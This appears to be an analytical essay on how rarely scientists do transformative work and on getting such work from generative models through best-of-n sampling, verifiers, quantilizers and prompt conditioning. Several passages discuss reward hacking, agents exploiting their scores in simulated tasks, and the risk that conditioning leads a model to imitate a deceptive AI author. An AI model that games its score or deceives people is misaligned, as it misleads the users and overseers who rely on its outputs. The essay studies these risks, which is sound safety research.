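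Credit can become very unequal even between two equally good scientists, as a simple model shows. A bag starts with one red ball and one blue ball, one for each scientist. Each new reader draws a ball at random, credits the scientist of that color, and returns the ball with another of the same color. After many readers, red's share of the credit settles at a level that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, so there is a 1 in 5 chance that one scientist ends up with more than 90 percent. A historian who saw only a split that uneven would probably conclude that one scientist was far more able.

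Real science seems less extreme, at least when two teams finish the same work at nearly the same time. In the structural biology study that Clancy describes, most teams that lost the race still published, and they received only about 20 percent fewer citations than the winners. The citation penalty was larger when the two publications were further apart in time. INSEAD Knowledge notes that scientists are rewarded for being first, but several teams can share the credit, and journals sometimes print matching discoveries side by side.

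Lists of great scientists leave out more deserving people than reference lists do. A book with a hundred places may include Darwin but leave out Wallace. If one equally good scientist is missing for every name, the ability is twice as common as the credit, or one bit less rare. Cumulative advantage can also put a scientist of ordinary ability on the list. If that explained half of the names, exceptional ability would be one bit rarer among the people credited than the list suggests. I know of no good estimate of either effect, and the two may roughly cancel.

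### Whether progress needs the top few

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930) that experimental science owes much of its progress to mediocre people. He argued that science divides problems into small parts and provides reliable methods, so people with modest gifts can add useful results. Sociologists later named this the Ortega hypothesis. If it is right, the rarity of great scientists matters less for AI, because many average contributions could produce the same progress.

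In a 1972 paper called *The Ortega Hypothesis*, the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested whether ordinary researchers lay the foundations for important discoveries. If they do, physicists should often cite them. The Coles found that physicists, including those whose own papers had little influence, mostly cited a small group of eminent colleagues. They tentatively concluded that the number of scientists could be reduced without slowing science. More recently, Ioannidis and colleagues found that a small core of steady publishers was behind most highly cited papers, which is further evidence of concentration.

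Citations are a weak test of who was necessary, though. Authors seldom cite the technician who made the instrument work or the dozens of groups whose failures ruled out other explanations. Cumulative advantage also brings more citations to scientists who are already famous. And no one could have known in advance which scientists to keep, so a policy that cut researchers who seemed unpromising might remove the next transformative one. A study of 647,000 physics papers, included in the review by Wu and colleagues, found that newcomers produced more disruptive work than established scientists, even as the field came to rely more on its elite.

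The Coles' evidence also concerns what would happen if ordinary researchers left. To learn whether science needs its elite, we would have to remove them and see whether others made the same discoveries. Multiple discovery is the closest thing we have to that experiment. It suggests that others often would make them, at least when many people could see that the problem was important. Clancy thinks ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterward are more easily lost, because few people are working on them.

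So the Ortega hypothesis is probably wrong about who writes the most influential papers, but people just below the top few may still be able to replace them. A generative model is therefore unlikely to succeed by producing large quantities of average work, but the level it has to reach may be well below that of the single best person in a field.

### How far the corrections move the estimate

The largest correction comes from the fall in success rates after 1900. If the ability is as common among modern researchers as it was among earlier ones, at least 1 in 2,000 modern researchers has it. That would be at least 15,000 people since 1900, about 50 of whom made the list. But researchers before 1900 may have been a more select group, because many had to pay for their own work, which kept out people without much interest as well as people without money. If they were ten times as likely as modern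 researchers to have the ability, which is a guess, the modern figure would be 1 in 20,000.

| Reason that credit and ability differ | Assumption | Change from 18.2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer openings or less credit per researcher since 1900 | Early researchers equally able | −7.2 |
| The same | Early researchers ten times as likely to be able | −3.9 |
| Rivals who succeeded or came close | 1.5 to 1.9 people per discovery | −0.6 to −0.9 |
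| Rivals who would have succeeded within 30 years | Four people per discovery | −2.0 |
| Barriers that kept people out of research | Able people excluded as often as others | 0 |
| Barriers within research | Able researchers 17 percent more likely to succeed without them | −0.2 |
| Equally good scientists without credit | One for each name | −1.0 |
| Ordinary scientists with too much credit | Half of the names | +1.0 |

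Nearly all the corrections make the ability more common than the credit. Simply adding them together could overcount, because the same person may appear in several rows. For example, someone who lost a race to a discovery in 1960 is both a rival and a researcher who had fewer openings than Faraday did. A reasonable working figure for the ability is 1 in 20,000, or 14.3 bits, with a range of about 11 to 17 bits. At that rate, 1,500 of the 30 million researchers would have the ability, or 15 for each name on the list.

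On these figures, about 14 of the 18 bits belong to the person and 4 to the situation. A model that imitated one of the 1,500 would still need those 4 bits, but they may be easier to supply than the other 14, because a prompt can recreate a promising situation. If 1 able scientist in 15 finds an opening, 15 well-chosen problems would give the model one opening on average, whereas a historical scientist could try only a few problems in a lifetime.

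Openings may also be getting rarer. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year. If the chance of finding an opening falls as fast, it halves every 14 years, and each halving adds one bit of rarity. If Simonton is right about a field, no number of problems from that field will be enough, however able the scientist the model imitates.

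## Selecting rare work from many samples

The simplest way to get rare work from a generative model is to keep drawing samples until one is good enough. Suppose a model imitates a random researcher each time, and each sample has a chance p of being transformative. A success then takes 1/p samples on average, or 300,000 at the central estimate. The chance that n samples all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn), so a search of 300,000 samples still fails 37 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance of at least one success, e^(−pn) has to fall to 1/20, which gives

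n = ln(20)/p

Since ln(20) is almost exactly 3, the search needs about 900,000 samples.

| What has to turn up | Average number of samples | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ability to transform a science (1 in 20,000) | 20,000 | 60,000 | 92,000 |
| A scientist credited with doing so (1 in 300,000) | 300,000 | 900,000 | 1.4 million |
| A transformative paper (1 in 1 million) | 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million |

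At a dollar per sample, 900,000 samples would cost less than many research projects do.

The formula assumes that every sample has the same chance of success, but samples on one problem tend to succeed or fail together. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, had an average success rate of 27 percent per try on a set of 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries each would have solved 96 percent of them. Given the measured rate for each problem, ten tries would be expected to solve only 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Adding a second model helped less than expected because both mostly failed on the same problems.

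In science, the choice of problem matters as much as the number of samples. Suppose only 1 problem in 15 can yield a transformative result, and a sample on such a problem succeeds 1 time in 20,000. The overall success rate is still 1 in 300,000. But if someone spends all 900,000 samples on one problem chosen at random, the chance of success is about 7 percent instead of 95 percent. Spreading the samples evenly over 15 problems, exactly one of which can yield such a result, brings the chance back to 95 percent.

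### How far best-of-n moves a model

Drawing n samples and keeping the one with the highest score is called best-of-n. Researchers usually measure its effect on a model's outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of how many times more likely selection makes the outputs it returns. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, equal to 1.44 bits. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most

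ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranking all possible outputs by score. Let u be the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than a given output. For a single random sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which selection changes the probability of an output at that rank. Averaged over selected outputs, the logarithm of this factor is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives the formula.

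With 300,000 samples, the formula gives 11.6 nats, or 16.8 bits. That is about 1.4 bits less than the 18.2 bits of rarity, because the best of n samples often falls short of the top 1/n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, selection can at most make the better one certain, which is a KL divergence of 0.69 nats however large n becomes. If the scores have few ties, the formula is nearly exact when the model is very unlikely to produce the same output twice, which is true of texts as long as a scientific paper.

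The divergence grows slowly with n, and going from 1,000 samples to 300,000 adds only 5.7 nats. Because the divergence is an average, a small value doesn't rule out a large increase in the probability of a particular output. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of the highest-scoring outputs by nearly n, so if one of them is harmful, taking 300,000 samples can make it almost 300,000 times as likely.

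Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of n samples beats a single new sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because the new sample is as likely as any of the others to be the best of all n + 1. This limit is about 91 percent for 10 samples and 99 percent for 100. A test that only measures how often the selected output beats an ordinary one therefore can't distinguish a very good paper from a transformative one.

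### Why the verifier is the harder limit

Nine hundred thousand samples are of no use unless someone can find the three or so good ones. Suppose a verifier passes every genuine success but also wrongly passes 1 in 1,000 ordinary samples. Out of 300,000 samples, it passes about one genuine success and 300 ordinary samples, so only about 1 accepted sample in 300 is genuine. More generally, if the verifier passes a share t of genuine successes and a share f of everything else, the genuine share of what it accepts is

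pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this to a verifier that never misses a success (t = 1).

| Ordinary samples wrongly passed | Genuine share if successes are 1 in 300,000 | Genuine share if successes are 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 33% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 25% | 83% |
| 1 in 1 million | 77% | 98% |

A pass from the verifier provides log₂(t/f) bits of evidence, where t is the rate at which it passes good work and f is the rate at which it passes bad work. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 gives about 10 bits. Reaching even odds takes 18.2 bits, so a sample that passes is still 8.2 bits short, which means its odds of being the rare work are about 1 in 300.

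Drawing more samples does not make up the difference. Iyengar derives the chance of getting a genuine success when someone picks at random among the accepted samples. It equals the share of accepted samples that are genuine, multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where s is the chance that the verifier accepts a random sample and n is the number of samples. In the example above, the maximum chance is a third of 1 percent. The first 3,000 samples bring the chance to 95 percent of that maximum, so the other 897,000 add almost nothing.

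Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found the same limit in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They had models write code until it passed a set of tests, then ran more thorough tests on the code that passed. Passing code from weaker models was wrong more often. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's passing code, the weak model can't catch up however many times it tries.

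Whether a ceiling of 1 in 300 is a failure depends on how much harm a mistake does. Stroebl and colleagues subtracted a penalty each time wrong code passed, and found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computing, and was zero when the penalty was large enough. Software with hidden bugs can do serious damage, but a worthless paper wastes a few hours of its readers' time. Reading 300 papers would be well worth the time if one of them contained general relativity.

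The readers would still have to recognize it among 300 papers that had already passed one check. If the readers erred as rarely as the first verifier, and independently of it, 77 percent of the papers that passed both checks would be genuine. But verifiers tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined eight language models that judged mathematics answers. On average, a judge accepted 93 percent of correct answers and 51 percent of wrong ones, so its approval provided only 0.9 bits of evidence that an answer was correct. A third of wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, compared with the roughly 15 percent expected if the judges had erred independently.

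In mathematics, taking the majority of nine judgments gave no real gain over a single judgment. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the gain was 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the number of samples. The answers came from a 2024 model, and both it and the judges are well behind the best current systems. As judges, those systems may be worth more than 0.9 bits. Better judges could still make the same mistakes as each other, especially if they were trained on the same text.

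Long searches also produce less reliable successes. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before an answer passed an automatic check. Human experts then rechecked the passing answers and rejected 28 percent when the model had needed two attempts, 35 percent for three or four, and 49 percent for five to eight. The two language models that rechecked the same answers caught at most half as many errors. Eight attempts is a very short search compared with 300,000, but reliability falls for the same reason as in the formula: when genuine successes are rarer, mistakes make up more of the answers that pass.

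Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to catch. Across 17 models, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed a standard set of tests rose from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31 percent for GPT-4o. Developers of a research model would have to remeasure the verifier's error rate each time they improved the model.

### Proofs and theories

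Programs that check formal proofs avoid most of these problems. If a proof passes, it is correct, so f is zero and the only limit is how many samples someone can afford. This is partly why AI's most famous research results of 2026 are in mathematics.

Even a correct proof may not be new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI system screened 700 conjectures that a database of Paul Erdős's problems listed as open, and human experts then evaluated its answers. They classed 13 of the conjectures as addressed. Five of the solutions seemed new, but the other eight were already in the literature. A proof checker can't detect whether a solution has already been published, and it can't judge importance, which matters here because most correct theorems do not found a field.

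A new theory often can't be checked at first. A committee of geologists acting as the verifier in 1912 would probably have rejected Wegener's paper on continental drift, which took about half a century to win acceptance. Such errors lower t, the fraction of genuine successes the verifier recognizes. A verifier that recognizes only one genuine success in ten needs ten times as many samples as one that recognizes them all. If it also wrongly accepts the same fraction of ordinary papers, each paper it accepts is about ten times less likely to be genuine. If the deciding evidence takes 20 years to arrive, drawing more samples will not shorten the wait.

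*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes AI tools for research in economic theory, with one AI system trying to refute arguments that another helped to produce. It warns that a claim may still be wrong even if the first system fails to refute it. If both systems rely on the same flawed lemma, the error goes unnoticed.

At an hour per paper, one human expert working full time would need 450 years to read 900,000 papers. Some automatic screening is therefore unavoidable, and for new theories it would have to rely on the kinds of judges that make these errors.

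### Where more selection stops helping

Some verifiers score samples instead of passing or rejecting them. If the scores are imperfect, the highest-scoring sample may be one that the verifier overrates, and a larger pool contains more such samples. Researchers call this problem reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a "hacking threshold", the point beyond which stronger selection lowers the true quality of the output.

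Not every imperfect score has such a threshold. The same paper shows that quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks outputs perfectly, so selecting on it does no harm. The harm depends on whether errors are concentrated in the kinds of output that selection favors. In one case from the paper, a change to a prompt raised a model's score for matching the desired explanations from 23 to 80 percent. The change led the model to imitate their wording but did not make it more precise at identifying defects.

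Recent experiments show that the scores can soon stop helping. The test set behind Iyengar's mathematics figures has 10,000 samples per problem. At least one sample was correct for 98 percent of the problems, but the accuracy of choosing the most common answer stayed near 43 percent. A score that combines many verifiers picked the right answer 86 to 93 percent of the time on another set of mathematics problems, but only about 43 percent of the time on GPQA, where it did worse than a single judge. A score that works well in one field can therefore work poorly in another, and a new field has no past results to test it on.

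*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found reward hacking in robots that choose among 75 candidate actions. Picking an action at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be picked, worked better than always taking the top one. In one test, the share of tasks the robot completed safely rose from 48.7 to 53.0 percent, and safety violations fell from 7.8 to 5.2 percent. The paper calls this a modest improvement.

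*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a larger effect in language models. With ordinary best-of-n, quality rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. The remedy is to train a second model to predict the verifier's internal features on typical responses. When the prediction is poor, the response is probably unfamiliar, so its score is reduced. With this penalty, quality kept improving with more samples.

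Penalizing unfamiliar responses suits ordinary questions better than this search. A transformative paper is unfamiliar almost by definition, since Simonton's test requires ideas beyond those that existing expertise would lead to. The penalty could therefore remove the papers the search is meant to find.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, bound the loss that results when the verifier and the truth disagree about which of two typical outputs is better. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so selection can magnify these disagreements up to n times. If ε is the rate of disagreement, the bound grows as n·ε·ln(1/ε), apart from a constant factor. If that constant were 1, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would leave no guarantee beyond roughly 1,000 samples. For the guarantee to hold at 300,000 samples, the verifier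 could misjudge only about 1 pair in 5 million.

They also prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to the best possible method, but they measure success by how often the output beats an ordinary output. That measure can't be used to distinguish very good papers from transformative ones.

To stop the loss from growing with n, Sriraman and Block choose at random from the top 1/M of the samples instead of taking the best one. No output then becomes much more than M times as likely, however many samples someone draws. This method is a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

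### The quantilizer's guarantee

Taylor's quantilizer takes a base distribution over actions, a score for each action, and a fraction q. It ranks the actions from highest to lowest score and selects from the top until the base probabilities of the selected actions add up to q. It then picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The actions above the cut-off have a combined base probability of q, so dividing each one by q makes the total 1. Each action in this group has Q(a) = γ(a)/q, and every action below the cut-off has Q(a) = 0. If one action straddles the cut-off, it gets only the probability that is left over, which is no more than γ(a)/q. So for every action,

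Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

With q = 0.1, for example, an action that people take 2 percent of the time has at most a 20 percent chance.

The bound on harm follows directly. Let c(a) be the cost of an action, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under γ

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent of its base distribution has at most 10 times the expected harm of that distribution, and one that picks from the top 1 percent has at most 100 times. The proof does not assume anything about which actions are harmful, so the limit also covers harms that nobody has thought of.

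Taylor also proved that no other method with the same protection against every possible cost achieves a higher expected score. If a method gave some action a probability above γ(a)/q, a cost that fell only on that action would break the bound. Every method with this protection must therefore keep each action's probability within that limit, and the highest expected score comes from giving the best actions as much probability as the limit allows.

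MIRI adds that this may answer an old objection to limited agents, that a limited agent might build an unlimited one to do its work. If people in the base distribution rarely do that, the quantilizer's chance of doing it is limited too.

### What one in 300,000 does to the guarantee

To pick only from the top 1 in 300,000 samples, a quantilizer needs q = 1/300,000, which limits the probability of any harm to at most 300,000 times its base probability. This bound is 3 in 10,000 if the base probability is one in a billion, and 0.3 if it is one in a million. For harms with a base probability above 1 in 300,000, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no protection.

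| Base probability of the harm | Bound at q = 1/100 | Bound at q = 1/20,000 | Bound at q = 1/300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 50,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 50 million | 3 in 10 million |

Each bit of selection uses up one bit of safety margin. A one-in-a-billion chance is 29.9 bits, so 18.2 bits of selection leave 11.7 bits, or about 1 in 3,300.

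These bounds apply to a single selected output. A laboratory that used 1,000 outputs selected in this way, each with a 3 in 10,000 chance of the harm, would have a 26 percent chance of suffering it at least once.

It would also be hard to show that the base probability is as low as one in a billion. The formula for the number of samples applies here too. To show with 95 percent confidence that a harm is no more common than p, testers need ln(20)/p samples without a single case. For one in a billion, that is 3 billion samples, and somebody has to correctly judge each one harmless. If testers drew only the 900,000 samples that the search itself needs and found no harm, they could conclude only that the base probability is below 1 in 300,000. The upper bound on the probability of harm in a selected output would then be 1, so they would have learned nothing about the selected outputs.

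The bound is a worst case, though. It is reached only if every harmful output is among the top-scoring ones. The actual probability of harm is

base probability × (share of harmful outputs that score in the top q) / q

If harmful outputs score like any others, the share of them that scores in the top fraction q is also q, and selecting from that fraction doesn't change the risk. If 1 in 1,000 harmful outputs scores in the top 1 in 300,000 of all outputs, selection raises the risk 300-fold, so a harm with a base probability of one in a million would reach 3 in 10,000. In research, score and harm may be fairly strongly connected, because a paper on a powerful new technology might score highly for the same reason that it is dangerous. Nobody seems to have measured what share of harmful scientific outputs would score this highly.

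The guarantee weakens further if the quantilizer chooses one step at a time. With q = 1/100 at each of three steps, a particular sequence of actions can become a million times as likely. An unusual sequence can consist of steps that each look ordinary, as when someone orders several common chemicals that are dangerous in combination. Selecting whole plans avoids this multiplication but requires generating and scoring complete plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions by assuming that the hidden cost is a penalty within the decision problem, which would not cover every harm that comes from a combination of steps.

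### What the selection buys

Adam Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that quantilizing adds little to a generative model. Selecting an output from the top fraction q takes about 1/q samples and gains only log₂(1/q) bits of selection. Jermyn expects that developers would usually gain more by training a larger model for longer.

His other objection is that the risk rises with the power. A model that imitates good people might produce the work of a capable biologist. Selecting harder might produce the work of the same biologist at her best, or of one more capable than any now living, whose inventions could have worse side effects. It might also produce something nonhuman, such as a deceptive AI posing as a biologist, because heavy selection favors outputs that are rare in the base distribution. Taylor suggested a "targeted-impact" version that limits the quantilizer's effects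 only within a chosen domain, but Jermyn could not see how it differed from the ordinary one.

Jermyn is right about how much sampling is needed, but it is less clear that risk must rise with power. The bound allows the risk to rise as fast as 1/q but does not require it. Heavy selection may add little risk when the output is a proof that a program can check, because harmful outputs have no obvious advantage in being selected. They may have a large advantage when the output is a plan to change the world.

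A commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that maximize a score, not to make generative models safer. They do well by that comparison because a maximizer may choose an action no human would ever take, and the harm from such an action can exceed any multiple of the harm expected from the base distribution. The commenter worried more that the training data might itself be unsafe, which would make even a single sample risky.

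The commenter also suggested reducing the cost by training a new model on the selected outputs. If developers select the top 1 in 67 outputs, train a model to produce outputs like those, and do this three times in total, they reach the top 1 in about 300,000. Each later sample costs no more than an ordinary one. But even if each model learns its data perfectly, the limits multiply to 67 × 67 × 67, or about 300,000, so this saves money without strengthening the guarantee. Another commenter proposed a similar process of gradual improvement, and Jermyn replied that a smooth path could still lead from an average human to a dangerous model.

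The reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. Sriraman and Block's version shows that the selection is easy to program. The base distribution is the difficult part, because someone has to know how often it produces very rare harms.

### Costs without a limit

Another commenter on Jermyn's essay objected that the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost of an action has no upper limit. Jermyn agreed, and doubted that useful limits exist. The theorem allows actions of any cost, as long as the average cost under the base distribution is finite. But if the base distribution includes a tiny chance of a catastrophe whose cost has no limit, nobody can put a number on that average, so a limit of 300,000 times the average is of little use. The bound on the probability of the catastrophe still holds, however costly it is.

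Hidden benefits cause a different problem. In the SafeML workshop paper *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) divides an action's true value into the score the designer wrote down and a hidden part the designer left out. The designer knows only that the hidden losses in human demonstrations average no more than some amount k. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's expected value is at least its expected score minus k/q, and no other method has a better guarantee.

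If the hidden part can be very good as well as very bad, a quantilizer has no guarantee, and only plain imitation keeps one. Human actions might have large hidden benefits that offset equally large hidden harms, so that the average looks acceptable, but selecting by score could keep the harmful actions and discard the beneficial ones. If the hidden losses are limited but the hidden benefits are not, either imitation or full maximization has the best guarantee. Transformative research plausibly has large hidden benefits and harms, so it is a poor fit for the case in which quantilizers are best.

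Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a score that an agent could exploit. In the first, a car had to leave a valley, but the score rewarded being far to the right, so a maximizing agent stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning, so the agent leaned and fell over. The third was a pinball game in which the agent could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. The quantilizers learned from varying fractions of the highest-scoring human demonstrations, the smallest being the top 1 percent.

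The quantilizers did better than the maximizing agents on all three tasks. The top-1-percent quantilizer was also clearly better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation at driving and pinball. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, and Carey notes that the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, whereas the programs only approximated one from a limited number of demonstrations.

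Even the strongest selection in these experiments, the top 1 percent, was mild. It is equivalent to 6.6 bits, and for pinball it left about 4 of the 380 demonstrations to learn from. A quantilizer of this kind that selected 1 in 300,000 would need 300,000 demonstrations to keep even one.

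## Conditioning a model to produce rare work

Conditioning gives the model context in which rare work is more likely, so a search needs fewer samples to find it. A prompt that supplied 10 bits, making such work about 1,000 times more likely, would cut the average search from 300,000 samples to about 300, but prompts like that are hard to find.

### A prompt as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a prompt. In odds form it is

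odds after the prompt = odds before × P(prompt | rare work) / P(prompt | anything else)

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times as often the prompt appears with rare work as with other text. In the café example, the anniversary note made lobster eight times as likely, so such notes must be about eight times as common on lobster orders as on other orders.

For work as rare as 1 in 300,000, the likelihood ratio has to be 300,000, or 18.2 bits, to make it as likely as everything else combined. Making it 95 percent likely takes another factor of 19, for a total of 22.4 bits. Most facts about a document supply far less. If half of all transformative papers were in physics, compared with a tenth of other papers, asking for a physics paper would supply 2.3 bits.

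A description's rarity also limits how much it can raise the probability of any output. If a description E fits a share P(E) of all texts, conditioning on it multiplies that probability by at most 1/P(E). A description that fits 1 text in 100 can therefore raise it at most 100-fold, or 6.6 bits. For transformative work to become the most likely output, the description must fit fewer than about 1 text in 150,000, and "an excellent paper by a leading scientist" fits far more than that.

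Real models follow this rule only roughly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats a prompt as an observation from which the model infers what kind of world produced it. In an online discussion of the paper, Hubinger and colleagues said they don't expect the model to carry out that inference literally. A trained model may also give rare work a lower probability than its frequency in the training data, and the prompt would then need to supply more than 18.2 bits.

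### The impostors

Suppose that for every text that makes a scientific revolution, 1,000 others are presented as revolutionary but aren't. (The number is illustrative, since nobody has counted.) Asking a model for a revolutionary theory rules out the texts that aren't presented as revolutionary, which improves the odds from 1 in 300,000 to about 1 in 1,000, a gain of 8.2 bits. The other 10 bits have to come from details that the falsely presented texts can't match.

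Using stronger adjectives in the prompt won't make a model more likely to produce revolutionary work, because impostors use them at least as freely as genuine discoverers, who are often modest. In their 1953 paper on DNA, Watson and Crick said only that their structure had features of considerable biological interest. If a quarter of genuine revolutions announced themselves and every impostor did, asking for a revolution would lower the odds of getting a genuine one by a factor of four, to 1 in 4,000.

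Exaggerated praise in a prompt can make the output worse. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an essay on how language models respond to descriptions of characters, gives the example of a prompt about Jane, who has an IQ of 9,000 and a computer with unlimited power. On the internet, such descriptions appear mostly in bad fiction, where supposed geniuses make stupid mistakes when the plot requires it. A more modest description of a smart, honest assistant should therefore get better answers. Adding a sentence that insists the story is true doesn't help, because bad fiction can contain that sentence too. The essay concludes that a prompt should be unlikely to appear in any kind of text the user doesn't want.

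For a scientific theory, the prompt might include a result that only a correct theory would give. Einstein's 1915 calculation of Mercury's orbit, for example, matched an anomaly that astronomers had known about for decades. An impostor can easily write that a theory explains Mercury's orbit, so the claim alone supplies few bits of evidence. The full derivation supplies many more, but whoever writes the prompt must already have it, and deriving it is much of the discovery.

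Evidence from other people is easier to write into a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues consider a prompt for a definitive textbook on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. A book with that title and a list of endorsements could be an April Fools' joke, so they suggest adding that the book was online on several different days, that it did not first appear on April 1, and that other sources published detailed technical analyses of it.

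Suppose each such detail accompanies 90 percent of genuine revolutions and 30 percent of fake ones. Each then supplies 1.6 bits, so six or seven would make up the missing 10 if they were independent. They probably aren't, because a novelist who invents one glowing review can easily invent six. The model might also treat a very improbable set of observations as a prompt that somebody made up. Hubinger and colleagues note that it might then continue with more of the prompt instead of the textbook.

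### Asking for a source or a date

Hubinger and colleagues tried a small version of this with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. They gave it the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it began by writing that no single solution exists, which is how most articles with that heading would probably continue. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the heading, a reference to the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, the model wrote an introduction to a report that would present a full solution, and outlined what the report would cover.

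The second output looks better, but it is also what a good impostor would write. Hubinger and colleagues note that they had a prediction of an article claiming to solve alignment, and couldn't tell whether it was the model's best attempt at a solution. Each example was a single first attempt. OpenAI had also fine-tuned the model, so its outputs no longer simply followed the frequencies in its training text.

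They had earlier used a future date instead of the name of a research group, but dropped that example when further tests left them unsure that the effect was real. Research from 2050 should be better than today's, but a model that has only seen text from the past may treat a page dated 2050 as something a person wrote today and labeled 2050. When they asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. Its answers were erratic, however. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July.

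If a model can only predict what somebody might write now, it won't produce work that nobody now could plausibly write, even if it has the ability. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training the model on text in date order, so that it always has to predict text written later than anything it has seen. Alternatively, developers could label every training document with its true date and source, so that a future date in the same format would be more credible. They expect models can learn to predict the future in one of these ways, but Hubinger and colleagues did not test either.

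### When the likeliest author is an AI

Asking a model for better work can change who it imitates, as Hubinger and colleagues show with an example from chess. An exceptionally strong game in 1990 was almost certainly played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a strong enough game was almost certainly played by a computer. As AI improves, more of the best work comes from AI, so a prompt for outstanding research becomes evidence of an AI author. In one of their tests, a GPT-3.5 article on the future of AI ended with a line crediting "an AI writer".

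An AI author could be harmless, but the model might imitate a deceptive one, which would write whatever served its own purposes. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* calculates how this risk grows as conditions become less probable. Suppose that a condition has probability x in a world without a deceptive AI, and that such an AI, if it existed, would always arrange for the condition to be met. Conditioning on it then multiplies the odds that a deceptive AI exists by 1/x.

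| Model's prior probability of a manipulative AI | Probability after a condition with x = 1/1,000 | Probability after a condition with x = 1/300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 0.03% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.7% |

The result depends on the model's prior, which may differ from ours and is hard to measure. Hubinger and colleagues note that this prior limits how improbable a condition can be, because once the condition is less probable than the existence of a manipulative AI, such an AI becomes the better explanation. Adding conditions about the future, such as a disaster that stops chip production, can't lower the probability that such an AI already exists.

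These figures assume the worst case, an AI that can fake anything and tries to fake exactly what the user asked for. An improbable result can also have innocent explanations. A model conditioned on unusually good research might predict that the whole field is further along than expected, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this would limit how strange its predictions become. The table is therefore better read as a warning about very improbable requests than as a forecast.

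*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* turns the calculation into a rule that a condition's probability should never be below the prior odds of a manipulative AI multiplied by the odds of succeeding some other way. If the prior odds are 1 in a million and another plan has odds of 1 to 9, the limit is 1 in 9 million. At that limit, an honest output is only as likely as the other plan is to succeed. The rule would allow a condition with a probability of 1 in 300,000, but the essay warns that going anywhere near the limit requires extraordinary confidence in the probabilities.

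Hubinger and colleagues think careful conditioning might extend the safe use of a model from what a median human would do to what they call "max human", the most that any conceivable person or group could do. Only an AI could plausibly have produced work beyond that level. Transformative science is within the limit, since people have done it, but the circumstances also have to be plausible for human work. It is well within human range for a field to produce one new theory after decades of work, but a complete theory that appears overnight, with no earlier drafts or debate, may not be.

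They also advise against asking for more than the model can do. If a model can produce only good ordinary research, asking for revolutionary research makes it more likely to imitate an AI author without improving the research. To find the right level, they suggest ordering prompts from most to least probable, measuring the quality of the output for each, and stopping when it no longer improves. This works for tasks that people can grade quickly, but measuring the quality of new theories requires the same unreliable verifiers as selecting among them.

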